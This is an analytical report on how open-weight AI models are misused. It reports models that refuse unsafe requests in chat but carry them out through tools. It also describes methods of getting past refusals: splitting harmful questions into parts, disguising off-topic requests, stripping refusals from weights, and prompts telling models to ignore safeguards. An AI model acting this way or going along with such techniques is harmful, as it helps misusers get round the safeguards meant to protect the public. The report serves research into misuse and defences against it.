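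Some of the tasks in the study are harmful only in bulk. One "like" or one complaint about a seller does no damage, but thousands can mislead buyers or hurt a competitor. An agent passed a bulk task on the phone by completing two relevant actions, so the study gives little evidence about whether it could repeat an action a thousand times before the app's operator noticed.

Defining misuse by regulation makes the labels consistent, but it also counts whatever the regulator dislikes as misuse. The study's categories include posts that advocate against marriage and having children, and posts that flaunt wealth. The same definition would make the ministry's loyalty sorting acceptable wherever the law allowed it.

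### Harm split across requests

A harmful project can consist of requests that are each unremarkable. Brown and colleagues cite a threat report on people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. An honest applicant might have made any of the same requests, such as asking for a cover letter. They also cite the man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

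To measure how much such splitting helps, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a weak model could not answer and a strong one would refuse. They had a language model generate 4,800 candidates from an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge. They kept the 4,042 to which several strong models that did not refuse gave the same answer, then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained models refused, and finally those that weaker open-weight models usually got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, plus a set on computer security.

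The imagined attacker has a weak open-weight model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses. The table gives the share of the biology questions answered correctly when the attacker asked the strong model directly and when the attacker split each question up using the study's best method.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
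| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting a task helped the attacker most when the model refused often. The attacker gained little with o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions directly. On a different set of questions, which the models would answer anyway, splitting made the answers worse. A deployer who has a strong model that doesn't refuse therefore has no reason to split tasks. For open weights, splitting matters mainly when the deployer's own model is too weak and a hosted model has to supply the missing knowledge.

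Harmful tasks were hard to detect when split into separate requests. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they would rank a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard filter that checked one request at a time scored 0.60 on split tasks, and further training raised this to 0.76. A larger model scored 0.71 without the user's history and 0.86 with it. Using that history requires a provider who can link requests to one account, and a private server has no such provider.

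The experiment shows that splitting extracts answers, but not that it produces a weapon. It relied on agreement between models instead of expert checking, and it included only 50 biology questions. NIST adds that harm to public safety often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with, and that physical materials or existing controls may matter more to the outcome.

### Harmful material in harmless tasks

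A request can also pair a harmless task with harmful material, as when someone asks for a translation of instructions for making a weapon. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on such requests. It combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine everyday tasks, which gave 12,213 responses per model. An uncensored model wrote the passages, in ten categories from OpenAI's moderation policy, and OpenAI's moderation tool labelled each response harmful or harmless.

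Translation was the riskiest task, with models giving harmful responses to 51.2% of passages on average. The average was 40.0% for summarising and only 7.1% for writing new posts on a passage's topic. Across all nine tasks, the rate of harmful responses among open-weight models ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 to 43.8% for Qwen3. Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.2 responded harmfully 35.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Telling a model to check the material for safety first substantially reduced harmful responses.

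A filter that checks only the task would miss every harmful translation, while one that checks the output would catch many of them. But a label based on the output doesn't account for what the translation is for. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. Yet police officers, historians and content moderators all need translations of extremist texts, and the label would count those translations as harmful. The label is also imprecise, since the better automatic detectors that the researchers tested agreed with human judgement about 80% of the time.

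### Arguments over the authorisation definition

Limiting a model's functions may prevent harms that lists of outputs miss, because nobody has to recognise the harm, even when a request is split into twenty parts. This is Wang and colleagues' main practical argument for controlling functions. It is a good argument for this safeguard, but it doesn't settle whether every use of an excluded function counts as misuse.

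One objection is that the definition mixes commercial interests with safety. SECNEURON's intended uses include selling different functions to different clients and switching off social content when a child picks up a device. SECNEURON describes unauthorised use as a serious threat to the developer's intellectual property and, separately, as a possible breach of the law when someone writes harmful scripts. A customer who uses a function without paying for it and a criminal who writes malware have both committed "task abuse". A result showing that a lock reduces abuse could therefore mean that it protects the public or that it protects the developer's revenue.

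The definition also counts harmless acts as abuse, such as the hospital's rota script and the help-desk employee's homework essay, which is harmless to anyone outside the school. If such acts are common, they will dominate any count of incidents and make the dangerous ones harder to find.

A more political objection is that whoever grants the permissions decides what is wrong. A developer could prohibit research that criticises its model, or repairs by a competitor, and call both misuse. Companies may also be poor judges of harms that fall on other people. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which harm the company directly, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as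 damage to democratic processes. This evidence is indirect, because filings are written for investors and don't set permissions for customers, but it suggests that limits drawn up by companies would protect the companies first. The ministry's case is an example of what those limits might leave out.

On the other hand, nobody can list harms in advance. NIST notes that misuse is hard to anticipate because people can apply a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered, and that a model's dangerous abilities are also hard to predict. A list written in 2020 would have covered text such as spam and phishing emails, but not a phone agent that deceives a doctor. A permission, by contrast, excludes anything it doesn't mention until someone has considered it.

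The argument from testing is stronger. The AI Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so good test results for one purpose are no evidence about another. NIST warns that performance on one task may not be a reliable guide to performance on a related one. Suppose the hospital's staff move on from the rota script to one that calculates drug doses. They mean no harm, and no list of prohibited content includes arithmetic, but nobody has checked whether the model calculates doses correctly.

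CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a similar hypothetical example from office software. Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The tool is still only reading and summarising documents, but whether an applicant is rejected now depends on an ability that Microsoft may never have tested for this purpose.

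The testing argument supports requiring deployers to check a system before giving it a new purpose. It gives less reason to call unchecked uses "misuse", since carelessly using a model to calculate doses is closer to a mistake than to an attack. It also can't justify limits that exist only to protect revenue. The authorisation definition works best for setting the scope of a deployment and is a poor account of wrongdoing.

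### Unauthorised use and harmful use

Misuse can mean unauthorised use or harmful use. *Unauthorised use* breaks limits set by someone entitled to set them, whether in a licence, a contract, an employer's policy or a regulation. *Harmful use* contributes to serious harm to other people, regardless of who permitted it. A use can be either, both or neither.

The homework essay, the rota script and the rival product are all unauthorised. The first two are not harmful, and whether the rival product's developer deserves protection is a question for commercial law. The ministry's sorting is authorised, since the ministry set its own limits, but it is harmful if officials use it to punish people. The poison purchase and the weapons project are harmful, and they are unauthorised under a licence that forbids crime. Without that term, they would still be harmful and criminal law would still apply.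 An untested dose calculator is unauthorised, and becomes harmful if its errors injure patients. A use can be harmful without intent, so anyone assessing blame has to establish intent separately.

Distinguishing unauthorised use from harmful use also helps in interpreting the experiments. Sun and colleagues combine the two in one score, because a post against marriage and an order for poison ingredients both break a regulation. A model could improve its score by refusing to write the posts and still place the order. Brown and colleagues focus on harmful use, although their questions measure knowledge rather than damage. SECNEURON's locks restrict unauthorised use, and they reduce harmful use only to the extent that the harm depends on a locked function.

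Hardly anyone other than the state limits what a hobbyist can do with a permissively licensed model at home, so little of that use can be unauthorised, though it can still be harmful. In a hospital, management, a regulator or a supplier may set limits, and one may permit a use that another has not authorised.

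## Using a function the deployment was meant to exclude

Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose model is for diagnosis and not for code, but they don't explain who wants the limit or what it is for. Both matter, because staff and managers could break the same limit on the same server in very different ways.

### Four uses of one server

A hospital clerk asks the model for a short, harmless script that merges two spreadsheets of ward supplies. As the clerk's employer, the hospital was entitled to forbid this, perhaps because its IT department doesn't want unreviewed scripts on office computers. The developer had that right only if its licence or a contract with the hospital said so.

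A hospital programmer uses the model to build a tool that ranks patients waiting for a scan, and doctors start relying on it before anyone has approved it. The tool could harm patients by ranking an urgent case too low. Hospital managers and medical software regulators can both forbid it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the reverse example: a model on a clinical research platform should only answer questions about the software, but a user asks it for a diagnosis. The answer could breach regulations, professional norms or the institution's policies even if it is technically correct.

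Limiting code generation would only partly protect against the ranking tool. If the tool uses the model to assess each patient, the main danger comes from the model's medical judgement, which the deployment permits. The programmer could have written the rest of the tool by hand.

A hospital systems administrator with a grudge has the model write malware that locks patients' records. This harms patients and staff, and perhaps other hospitals on the same network. It is a crime regardless of what the hospital or the developer permits.

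Finally, the hospital uses spare capacity on its server to sell coding help to local businesses. The customers get what they paid for. The developer loses revenue if it charges extra for coding, and a contract could have given the developer the right to forbid the sale.

The hospital itself breaks the limit only in the last case. A filter would still restrict the clerk and the programmer. A lock inside the weights, as SECNEURON proposes, is therefore most useful against a disloyal administrator or a disloyal hospital. Even with such a lock, the administrator could write the malware at home with a different model.

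### Four meanings of "excluded"

A function can be excluded from a deployment in four senses:

- *not offered*: the interface gives users no way to ask for it, like a form with boxes only for symptoms and test results;
- *forbidden*: a policy, contract or law prohibits its use;
- *refused*: the model declines requests for it;
- *absent*: the model can't do it, because it never learned how or because someone has removed or locked the ability.

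A function that is excluded in one sense may be available in others. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reports that people discovered in March that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot for taking orders, would also write Python programs. One programmer worked out how to reach it from other software, and another connected it to a coding tool. Chipotle had never advertised coding help, but the bot was able to give it and did not refuse. The company soon changed the service to block the connection, but only the hospital could make such a change on its own server.

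Leaving a function out of the instructions doesn't exclude it. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, a company that builds a product on Claude can restrict it to the product's core use. But if the company's instructions cover customer service for a piece of software and don't mention programming, Claude can typically answer a general coding question, because the company would probably want it to. A hospital that doesn't want the model to write code therefore has to state that in its instructions.

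A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out through tools, as in the tests of phone agents. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refuse in conversation with what they do when they can operate software tools. With tools, models carried out unsafe requests they had refused in chat, in some cases as many as 66% of them. If the hospital's model declines to write a script in a chat window, it may still run one when it has access to a command line.

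According to the enforcement argument, a deployer who owns the machine can remove a limit set in the interface or a refusal that comes from the system prompt, and can break a rule without being seen. A refusal trained into the model lasts until someone changes the weights. Leaving the ability out of the model or locking it is hardest to undo, although a deployer may be able to retrain the missing ability or break the lock.

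### The formal threat model

Wang and colleagues give a testable definition of absence. The developer trains a model *M* that can perform a set of tasks, and decides which deployers may perform which of them. A deployer's attributes, such as being a hospital with a valid licence, determine its set of authorised tasks, *A*. The remaining tasks are the unauthorised set, *U*. The deployer, who is again the adversary, receives a restricted version of the model, *M*′.

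Let *P*(*t*, *M*) be the performance of model *M* on task *t*. The restricted model has to meet two conditions:

1. For every task *t* in *A*: *P*(*t*, *M*) − *P*(*t*, *M*′) < γ(*t*)
2. For every task *t* in *U*: *P*(*t*, *M*′) < δ(*t*)

Performance on each authorised task must fall by less than a small margin, γ, and performance on each unauthorised task must stay below a ceiling, δ. The developer can choose a different margin and ceiling for each task, such as a lower ceiling for health than for storytelling. A third condition limits how often the deployer can extract unauthorised training data from the model.

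Performance here means the share of tokens (small pieces of text) in a test set that the model predicts correctly. Suppose the full model predicts 50% of tokens correctly in medical text and 70% in code. The developer sets a margin of 2 percentage points for medicine and a ceiling of 30% for code. A restricted model that scores 49% on medicine and 25% on code meets both conditions, while one that scores 49% and 40% retains too much coding ability. The ceiling can't be zero, because any general language model will predict some of the tokens in a program correctly.

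The ceiling applies to an average over a test set, so a model below it might still write an easy ten-line script. Both conditions apply to the model as the deployer receives it and don't cover what it could do after further training. Because they measure only ability, they don't distinguish the clerk's script from the administrator's malware.

Wang and colleagues also exclude deployers who pool their permissions from their main threat model. For example, a hospital with permission for medicine and a software firm with permission for code could together use both functions. The paper leaves preventing this to the developer's access policy or to additional protections such as trusted execution environments.

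### Experiments in keeping a model to its purpose

Earlier research on limiting a model's functions was meant for operators who wanted the limits. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) calls limiting a model in this way "scoping". It compares several methods for stopping problems such as shopping bots giving coding advice, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families.

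They sorted a large collection of instructions into categories, such as summarising and judging whether a review is positive. For each experiment they permitted some categories and forbade others, usually with 2,048 training examples on each side. They then tested the model on new requests from those categories and on kinds of request that it had not seen in training. The main methods were:

- a system prompt telling the model to refuse everything outside its purpose;
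- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers to permitted requests and a standard refusal for forbidden ones;
- preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse response to each request;
- a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity and decides whether to accept the request;
- circuit breakers, a form of training that keeps the internal activity for permitted requests as it was and pushes the activity for forbidden ones far from its original pattern, so that the model often produces gibberish.

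The table gives the results for a Mistral model permitted to do six kinds of language task, with mathematics and program tasks forbidden.

| Method | Refused permitted requests | Refused mathematics and program tasks | Refused unfamiliar kinds of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
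| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Training worked much better than a system prompt at making a model refuse the forbidden tasks, but the trained model could still answer other requests outside its purpose. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked better when the forbidden examples were more varied. The program tasks required the model to work out what a described function would return, not to write software, so the results are only indirect evidence about excluding code.

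Yunis and colleagues also tested prompts designed to get around the limits. Circuit breakers and the probe resisted these prompts better than the system prompt or fine-tuning did, but they conclude that "none of these methods are even close to perfect". They assumed that an attacker could edit only the text of a request, not the system prompt. This means they also assumed an operator who wanted the limits and controlled everything around the model.

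That assumption fails if the hospital is the adversary. The probe, which refused the most unfamiliar requests in the table, is a separate classifier, so the hospital can leave it out. If the hospital built its model by narrowing a public Mistral model, anyone can still download the original.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of models, including 20 open-weight ones. They used system prompts to turn each model into 21 assistants, each with a fixed purpose, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour. The off-topic requests were factual exam questions, asked plainly and then disguised to look relevant to the assistant's job.

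Llama 3.3 70B accepted 99.6% of permitted questions and refused 69.7% of plain off-topic ones, but it refused only 4.2% of disguised off-topic ones. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 76.4% of the disguised questions, but also more than a quarter of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model, accepted 99.8% of permitted questions and refused about 95% of both plain and disguised off-topic ones. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but its results show that a developer can train a model to stay within a purpose with high reliability.

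Some open-weight models improved greatly when each question was followed by a reminder to follow the system prompt. The reminder raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions to 85.4% and barely reduced its acceptance of permitted ones, but it cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of permitted questions from 73.7% to 37.1%. A deployer can also delete the reminder as easily as the system prompt.

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one, has lost control, and that its other safeguards may also be weak. They have some evidence of a wider failure. In a human resources assistant running on Llama, the refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for other questions after the model had answered a disguised one. But these were all exam questions, so the result doesn't show that a model that answers them will also help write malware.

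Two papers from 2026 extend scoping to images and actions. *Steering to Say No* adjusts the internal activity of models that handle both images and text, so that they refuse questions outside a chosen scope and still answer those within it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested models that check whether a coding agent's next action is one the user authorised. The test set had 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 authorised ones, and every model missed fewer violations when given an explicit statement of the scope.

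Those statements came from reference answers and were complete by design. All the out-of-scope actions arose from harmless requests. A hospital would have to write its own statement and keep it up to date, and managers who wanted to break the limit could write a broader statement.

### Why specialised models keep other abilities

Choosing a specialised model might be simpler, but it probably would not reliably exclude code. Wang and colleagues tested two specialised models: CodeLlama, a general model with extra training on code, and a storytelling model made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Both kept much of their ability at other tasks, because their training rewarded success at the chosen task and did nothing to suppress the rest. A medical model made the same way would probably still be able to write programs.

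*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) gives two reasons why narrow models are hard to make. Some skills may depend on simpler ones, so a model may need broad training before it can learn a narrow skill well. A network also tends to spread each skill over many parts and use the same parts for several skills, so pruning, which deletes parts of the network, can't cleanly remove one skill and leave another intact. Even so, the paper tentatively found that pruning produced better small, narrow models than distillation or training from scratch.

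SECNEURON's two conditions are harder to meet together when coding and diagnosis rely on the same parts of the network. Removing more of the network lowers performance on code but may also damage diagnosis, and removing less may leave too much coding ability. How far the two abilities can be separated depends on the model and on what counts as "code".

### Where code begins and ends

Code generation is a particularly hard function to exclude because harmless and harmful programs can use the same techniques. A backup program and ransomware, for example, can both search a disk and encrypt the files they find. Running generated code also turns a model's text into actions. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) studies models that analyse electricity networks by writing Python programs. These programs run with whatever privileges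 their environment gives them, and may silently analyse the wrong network and mislead grid operators. Code generation can't be excluded there because the model is deployed to write code.

Models also write code as an intermediate step that users never see. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system for limiting what AI agents may do, in which a model translates the user's task into a restricted form of Python. The system analyses this program without running it to work out which tools the agent needs and what values it may pass to them, then blocks everything else. This safeguard wouldn't work with a model that couldn't write code.

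Whether an output counts as "code generation" could depend on its form, its resemblance to existing programs, or whether a machine executes it. The table applies these three tests to outputs a hospital's model might produce.

| Output | Written in a formal notation | Resembles published programs | A machine carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formula | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Database query for patients overdue a test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
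| Test result arranged in labelled fields | Yes | Slightly | No, software only reads it |
| Request to the appointment-booking tool | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Dosing rule in plain English | No | No | No, a nurse does |
| Malware displayed on a screen | Yes | Yes | Only if someone runs it |

The test of form is too broad, because a diagnostic assistant may need to query records and return results in labelled fields. It also misses programs described in prose. The dosing rule passes as ordinary medical text, but a programmer could turn it into software in a few minutes. A model barred from formal notation could describe any program step by step in English, although someone would need the skill to translate it.

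SECNEURON defines a task by how closely text resembles a set of training data. In its experiments, "code" means text like a large collection of programs from the sharing site GitHub, and "health" means text like a set of biomedical questions and answers. This makes tasks measurable, but the boundaries between them are coarse. Wang and colleagues advise against separating Python from Java because the two are too alike, and treat them as one task. If two programming languages are too similar to separate, a lock is unlikely to block malware while allowing the hospital's database queries.

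The execution test is the most practical for a hospital that wants the limit. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends separating suggesting code from executing it, running programs in isolation, restricting which files they can change, and requiring approval before changes take effect. For security work, it treats a model's access to tools and credentials as more important than its ability to discuss the subject. The hospital could let its model query a read-only copy of its records and run nothing else. The clerk could still get a script, but would need approval to run it.

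This boundary depends on the software around the model, which the hospital's administrators control. It wouldn't stop the administrator with a grudge from copying malware off the screen and running it elsewhere, or the hospital from selling code to local businesses. A limit that prevents either has to be in the weights, where it can separate kinds of code only as far as the network's shared parts allow. Removing the model's ability to write malware may therefore also remove its ability to write the hospital's database queries.

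## Which deployers misuse models, and what has been observed

Whether a lock on code generation justifies the burden it places on a hospital depends partly on who would otherwise misuse the model. An administrator with a grudge has some skill, an employer's server and perhaps a few weeks, while a military laboratory may have hundreds of staff and several years. Zhang offers a way to record such differences before a developer tests or releases a model.

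### Six attributes of an adversary

Zhang places an adversary on six scales, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Runs a private copy of a model | Builds software around models | Changes a model's weights | Extends what the field can do |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Can plan an approach | Works and solves problems unaided | Has mastery and innovates |
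| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available tools | Restricted resources that someone else can withdraw | Self-controlled, purpose-built resources | Large, permanent facilities | – |
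| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

An adversary can be strong on one scale and weak on another. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with under $1,000 and several months to spend. Another is a criminal group of five with more money and better technical skills, but less than a week and little knowledge of its targets. "Moderately capable" would describe both, but they require different tests. The graduate already knows the science, so Zhang suggests measuring how much a model helps with planning, using participants with doctoral-level training. A test for the criminal group should measure how much missing knowledge the model supplies over several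 sessions.

Zhang based the money tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on its nerve gas programme. The time tiers have a weaker basis, because they combine the time terrorists spent planning with the time hackers stayed inside a network before detection. Zhang treats both as rough proxies.

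The scales cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so they fit fraud, abusive images and unauthorised use less well. Two of them are also harder to apply to open-weight models. Zhang reserves the fourth technical tier for people who can change weights, but someone in the second tier can download a model that another person has already altered to remove its refusals. A gaming computer belongs in the lowest infrastructure tier, but its owner fully controls any small model that runs on it.

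### Why tests need a stated adversary

Developers often measure a model's danger by how much it improves people's performance at a harmful task, but the result depends on who those people are. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 40% and specialists' from 70% to 75%. A company that tests novices will report an improvement of 30 percentage points, and one that tests specialists will report 5. A reader who doesn't know who took part might think the companies tested very different models.

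The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2%, an adversary who tries five times has about a 10% chance of success, and one who tries a hundred times has about an 87% chance. Assuming five attempts rather than a hundred therefore means assuming the adversary has less time and money. Zhang cites UK AI Security Institute findings that larger computing budgets are associated with higher success on cyber tasks, so a test on a small budget can underestimate what a wealthy or patient attacker could do.

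Few developers state these assumptions fully. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers of advanced models. Magic, which builds coding models, was unusually specific, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing. Other policies used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no adversary for weapons or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions.

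A profile can be ambiguous even when it specifies a technical tier. Zhang puts the radicalised graduate in the second tier, for people who run their own models, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer services. Two laboratories using that profile could give their participants quite different tools.

### Organisations and insiders

The next table applies Zhang's tiers to five groups of deployers who might misuse an open-weight model. The values are illustrative, and a range means that members of the group differ.

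| Deployer | Technical | Knowledge | Organisation | Infrastructure | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation drifting beyond its approved use | 2–3 | 3–5 | 5 | 3 | 3–5 | 5 |
| Insider | 2–4 | 2–4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Criminal reselling an altered model | 2–4 | 2–3 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2 | 4–5 |
| State or military body | 4–5 | 4–5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lone individual | 2 | 1–3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4 |

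An organisation that drifts beyond its approved use has full access to the weights, filters and logs. A hospital might install a model to summarise patients' notes, then a year later let it rank patients for scans to save time, without wanting to hurt anyone. It already has the staff and equipment for the new use, so the main obstacle is the testing and approval that should come first, and a busy department can skip both. Filters, a register of approved uses and outside audits can help managers who want to stay within the rules, especially if a regulator or insurer asks to see the records.

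The evidence for this profile is mostly general. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) states that many organisations adopt open-weight models for lower costs, privacy and control without addressing the risks. This makes drift plausible but doesn't document a case of it. Outsiders are unlikely to hear of one unless somebody is hurt or an employee complains.

An insider misuses an employer's server. An administrator can reach the weights and the logs, while a clerk may have only a chat window. The motive could be revenge, money or a favour for a friend. The insider depends on secrecy, because the employer can withdraw access as soon as it notices the misuse. The employer can also divide powers among administrators and copy the logs to a machine that no single administrator can alter. These defences don't stop an insider from running another model at home,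 but they protect what is available only at work, such as patients' records or a more powerful server. Public evidence is scarce here too, since the employer holds the records and has little reason to publish an embarrassing case.

### Resellers and free altered models

A criminal reseller takes an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed and sells either the file or access to a server running it. The reseller has full control of the model and wants money. Altering the model is fairly easy, because removing refusals takes few resources and other people give altered copies away. Finding customers, taking payment and keeping a server online are harder. The useful defences are therefore outside the model. Hosts can close accounts, platforms can remove files and investigators can follow payments.

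Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research that identified open-weight models trained specifically for malicious tasks. This is good evidence that such models exist, but it gives little indication of how many people buy them or what they achieve. Sellers have offered several criminal chatbots under the name WormGPT, and a buyer can't tell from the name whether the seller altered an open-weight model or just added a prompt to somebody else's hosted model.

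Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets where criminals trade stolen access to cloud-hosted models, with fraudulent bills that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. This trade suggests that many criminals value stronger models or ready-made computing power more than control of the hardware.

Abliteration, a start-up, runs a similar business openly. At the end of August 2026, it released a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, with the refusals removed. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the company promotes it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. The product still doesn't generate sexual material about children or text about self-harm. One critic warned of a grey market for companies that want unrestricted models, and another objected that an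 American company was selling dangerous functions without any regulation. The company and the criminal reseller may offer much the same abilities, so the technical change alone doesn't show which of them is misusing a model.

Most models altered to remove their original safeguards are free. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 such models, tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October, the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. It left up the same uploader's other unrestricted models and similarly marketed models from other people. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model can have its refusals removed without being designed for either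 purpose.

Stokel-Walker quotes opposing views on whether this matters. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees distributing altered models on a mass scale as different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Both can be right, since security researchers and novelists have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals, and free copies still spare an unskilled misuser some work.

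The count of 6,500 is also a poor measure of the number of distinct models. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count misses untagged models, and several entries may be the same model in different file formats. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports thousands of altered models with millions of downloads, using figures from Alice, a company that sells AI safety services. Download counts don't measure how often the models are used, or how often they are used to cause harm. An automated system may download the same file many times, a hobbyist may never open it, and a criminal may copy one download to a hundred machines.

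### States and military bodies

A state or military body can download open weights like anyone else, retrain them and run them in facilities closed to outsiders. It may want help with intelligence analysis, propaganda, cyberattacks or weapons research. It has plenty of money and staff, so it is more likely to be limited by the capability of the best available model or, in some countries, by the supply of advanced chips. Export controls and a developer's decision not to release its strongest weights could therefore matter, but refusal training and licence terms would hardly slow it down.

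In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an early Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, so the work was unauthorised, but whether it was also harmful depends on what the army did with the tool. The researchers had described ChatBIT in an academic paper, which is strong evidence that they built it but not that any military unit used it. A group that wanted to hide its work would not have published a paper, so secret programmes could look very different.

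### Lone individuals and abusive images

A lone individual can run a small model on a home computer, with complete control over the weights and no colleagues to notice misuse. The remaining obstacles depend on the person's aim. Zhang's radicalised graduate still faces practical constraints, including money, equipment and planning. Controls on dangerous materials could stop that person even if the model answers every question, and a model that never learned the relevant science would give less help. Someone who wants to make abusive images needs only a graphics card and a suitable model.

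This second kind of misuse is well documented. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence is stronger than it is for misuse of most text models because the images themselves are illegal and harmful, and investigators can examine them without seeing the machine that produced them. Investigators still can't count the people who make such images and never share them.

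Developers can filter abusive material out of the training data, and platforms can refuse to distribute models altered to produce it. Neither measure affects copies that offenders already have. Police can still investigate people who make or share the images, whatever model they used.

### Servers that strangers can use

The five deployers above all misuse a model on a machine they control or help to run. Many recent reports instead concern owners whose only fault was leaving a server open to the internet. These servers typically run Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine, but changing one setting can open it to everyone, and it requires no password.

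*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for around three-quarters of all observations. Almost half of the servers advertised models that could call software tools, which could let a stranger do more than generate text if the owner had connected those tools.

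Most of these findings don't show what the owners intended. SentinelOne found 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, with system prompts that instructed the model to ignore its safeguards. It treats this count as a minimum because its researchers could see only the prompts that servers disclosed. But such a prompt can have a harmless purpose, and on an open server someone other than the owner may have added it. The researchers also couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of servers, depending on the method, so investigators would often struggle to find the owner.

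Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, a German trade article, explains that outsiders can load, copy and create models on an open Ollama server as well as use them. This gives them part of a deployer's control, because they can choose which model runs, including one without refusals, while someone else pays for the hardware and electricity.

Cornelißen reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. The model lists on 4,209 of them (54.8%) contained signs of outside access. Some of the models had names that scanners appeared to have left as markers, and others had come from an unnamed internet address. This is fairly strong evidence that strangers had reached the servers, but it doesn't show that they used a model to harm anyone.

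Researchers can learn more about what strangers do from decoy servers, because they record every request. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks of autumn 2026. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, asked a model to generate anything. About three-quarters of the requests were attempts to find out what was on the server, such as which models it had. Counting every request as misuse would therefore greatly exaggerate the amount of misuse.

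Between March and May 2026, three outside operators powered offensive tools with decoys run by the security company Zenity, according to its *Bring your own agent*. Two ran automated systems for testing and breaking into networks. The third gave a coding agent instructions meant to suppress refusals and used it to analyse how websites worked.

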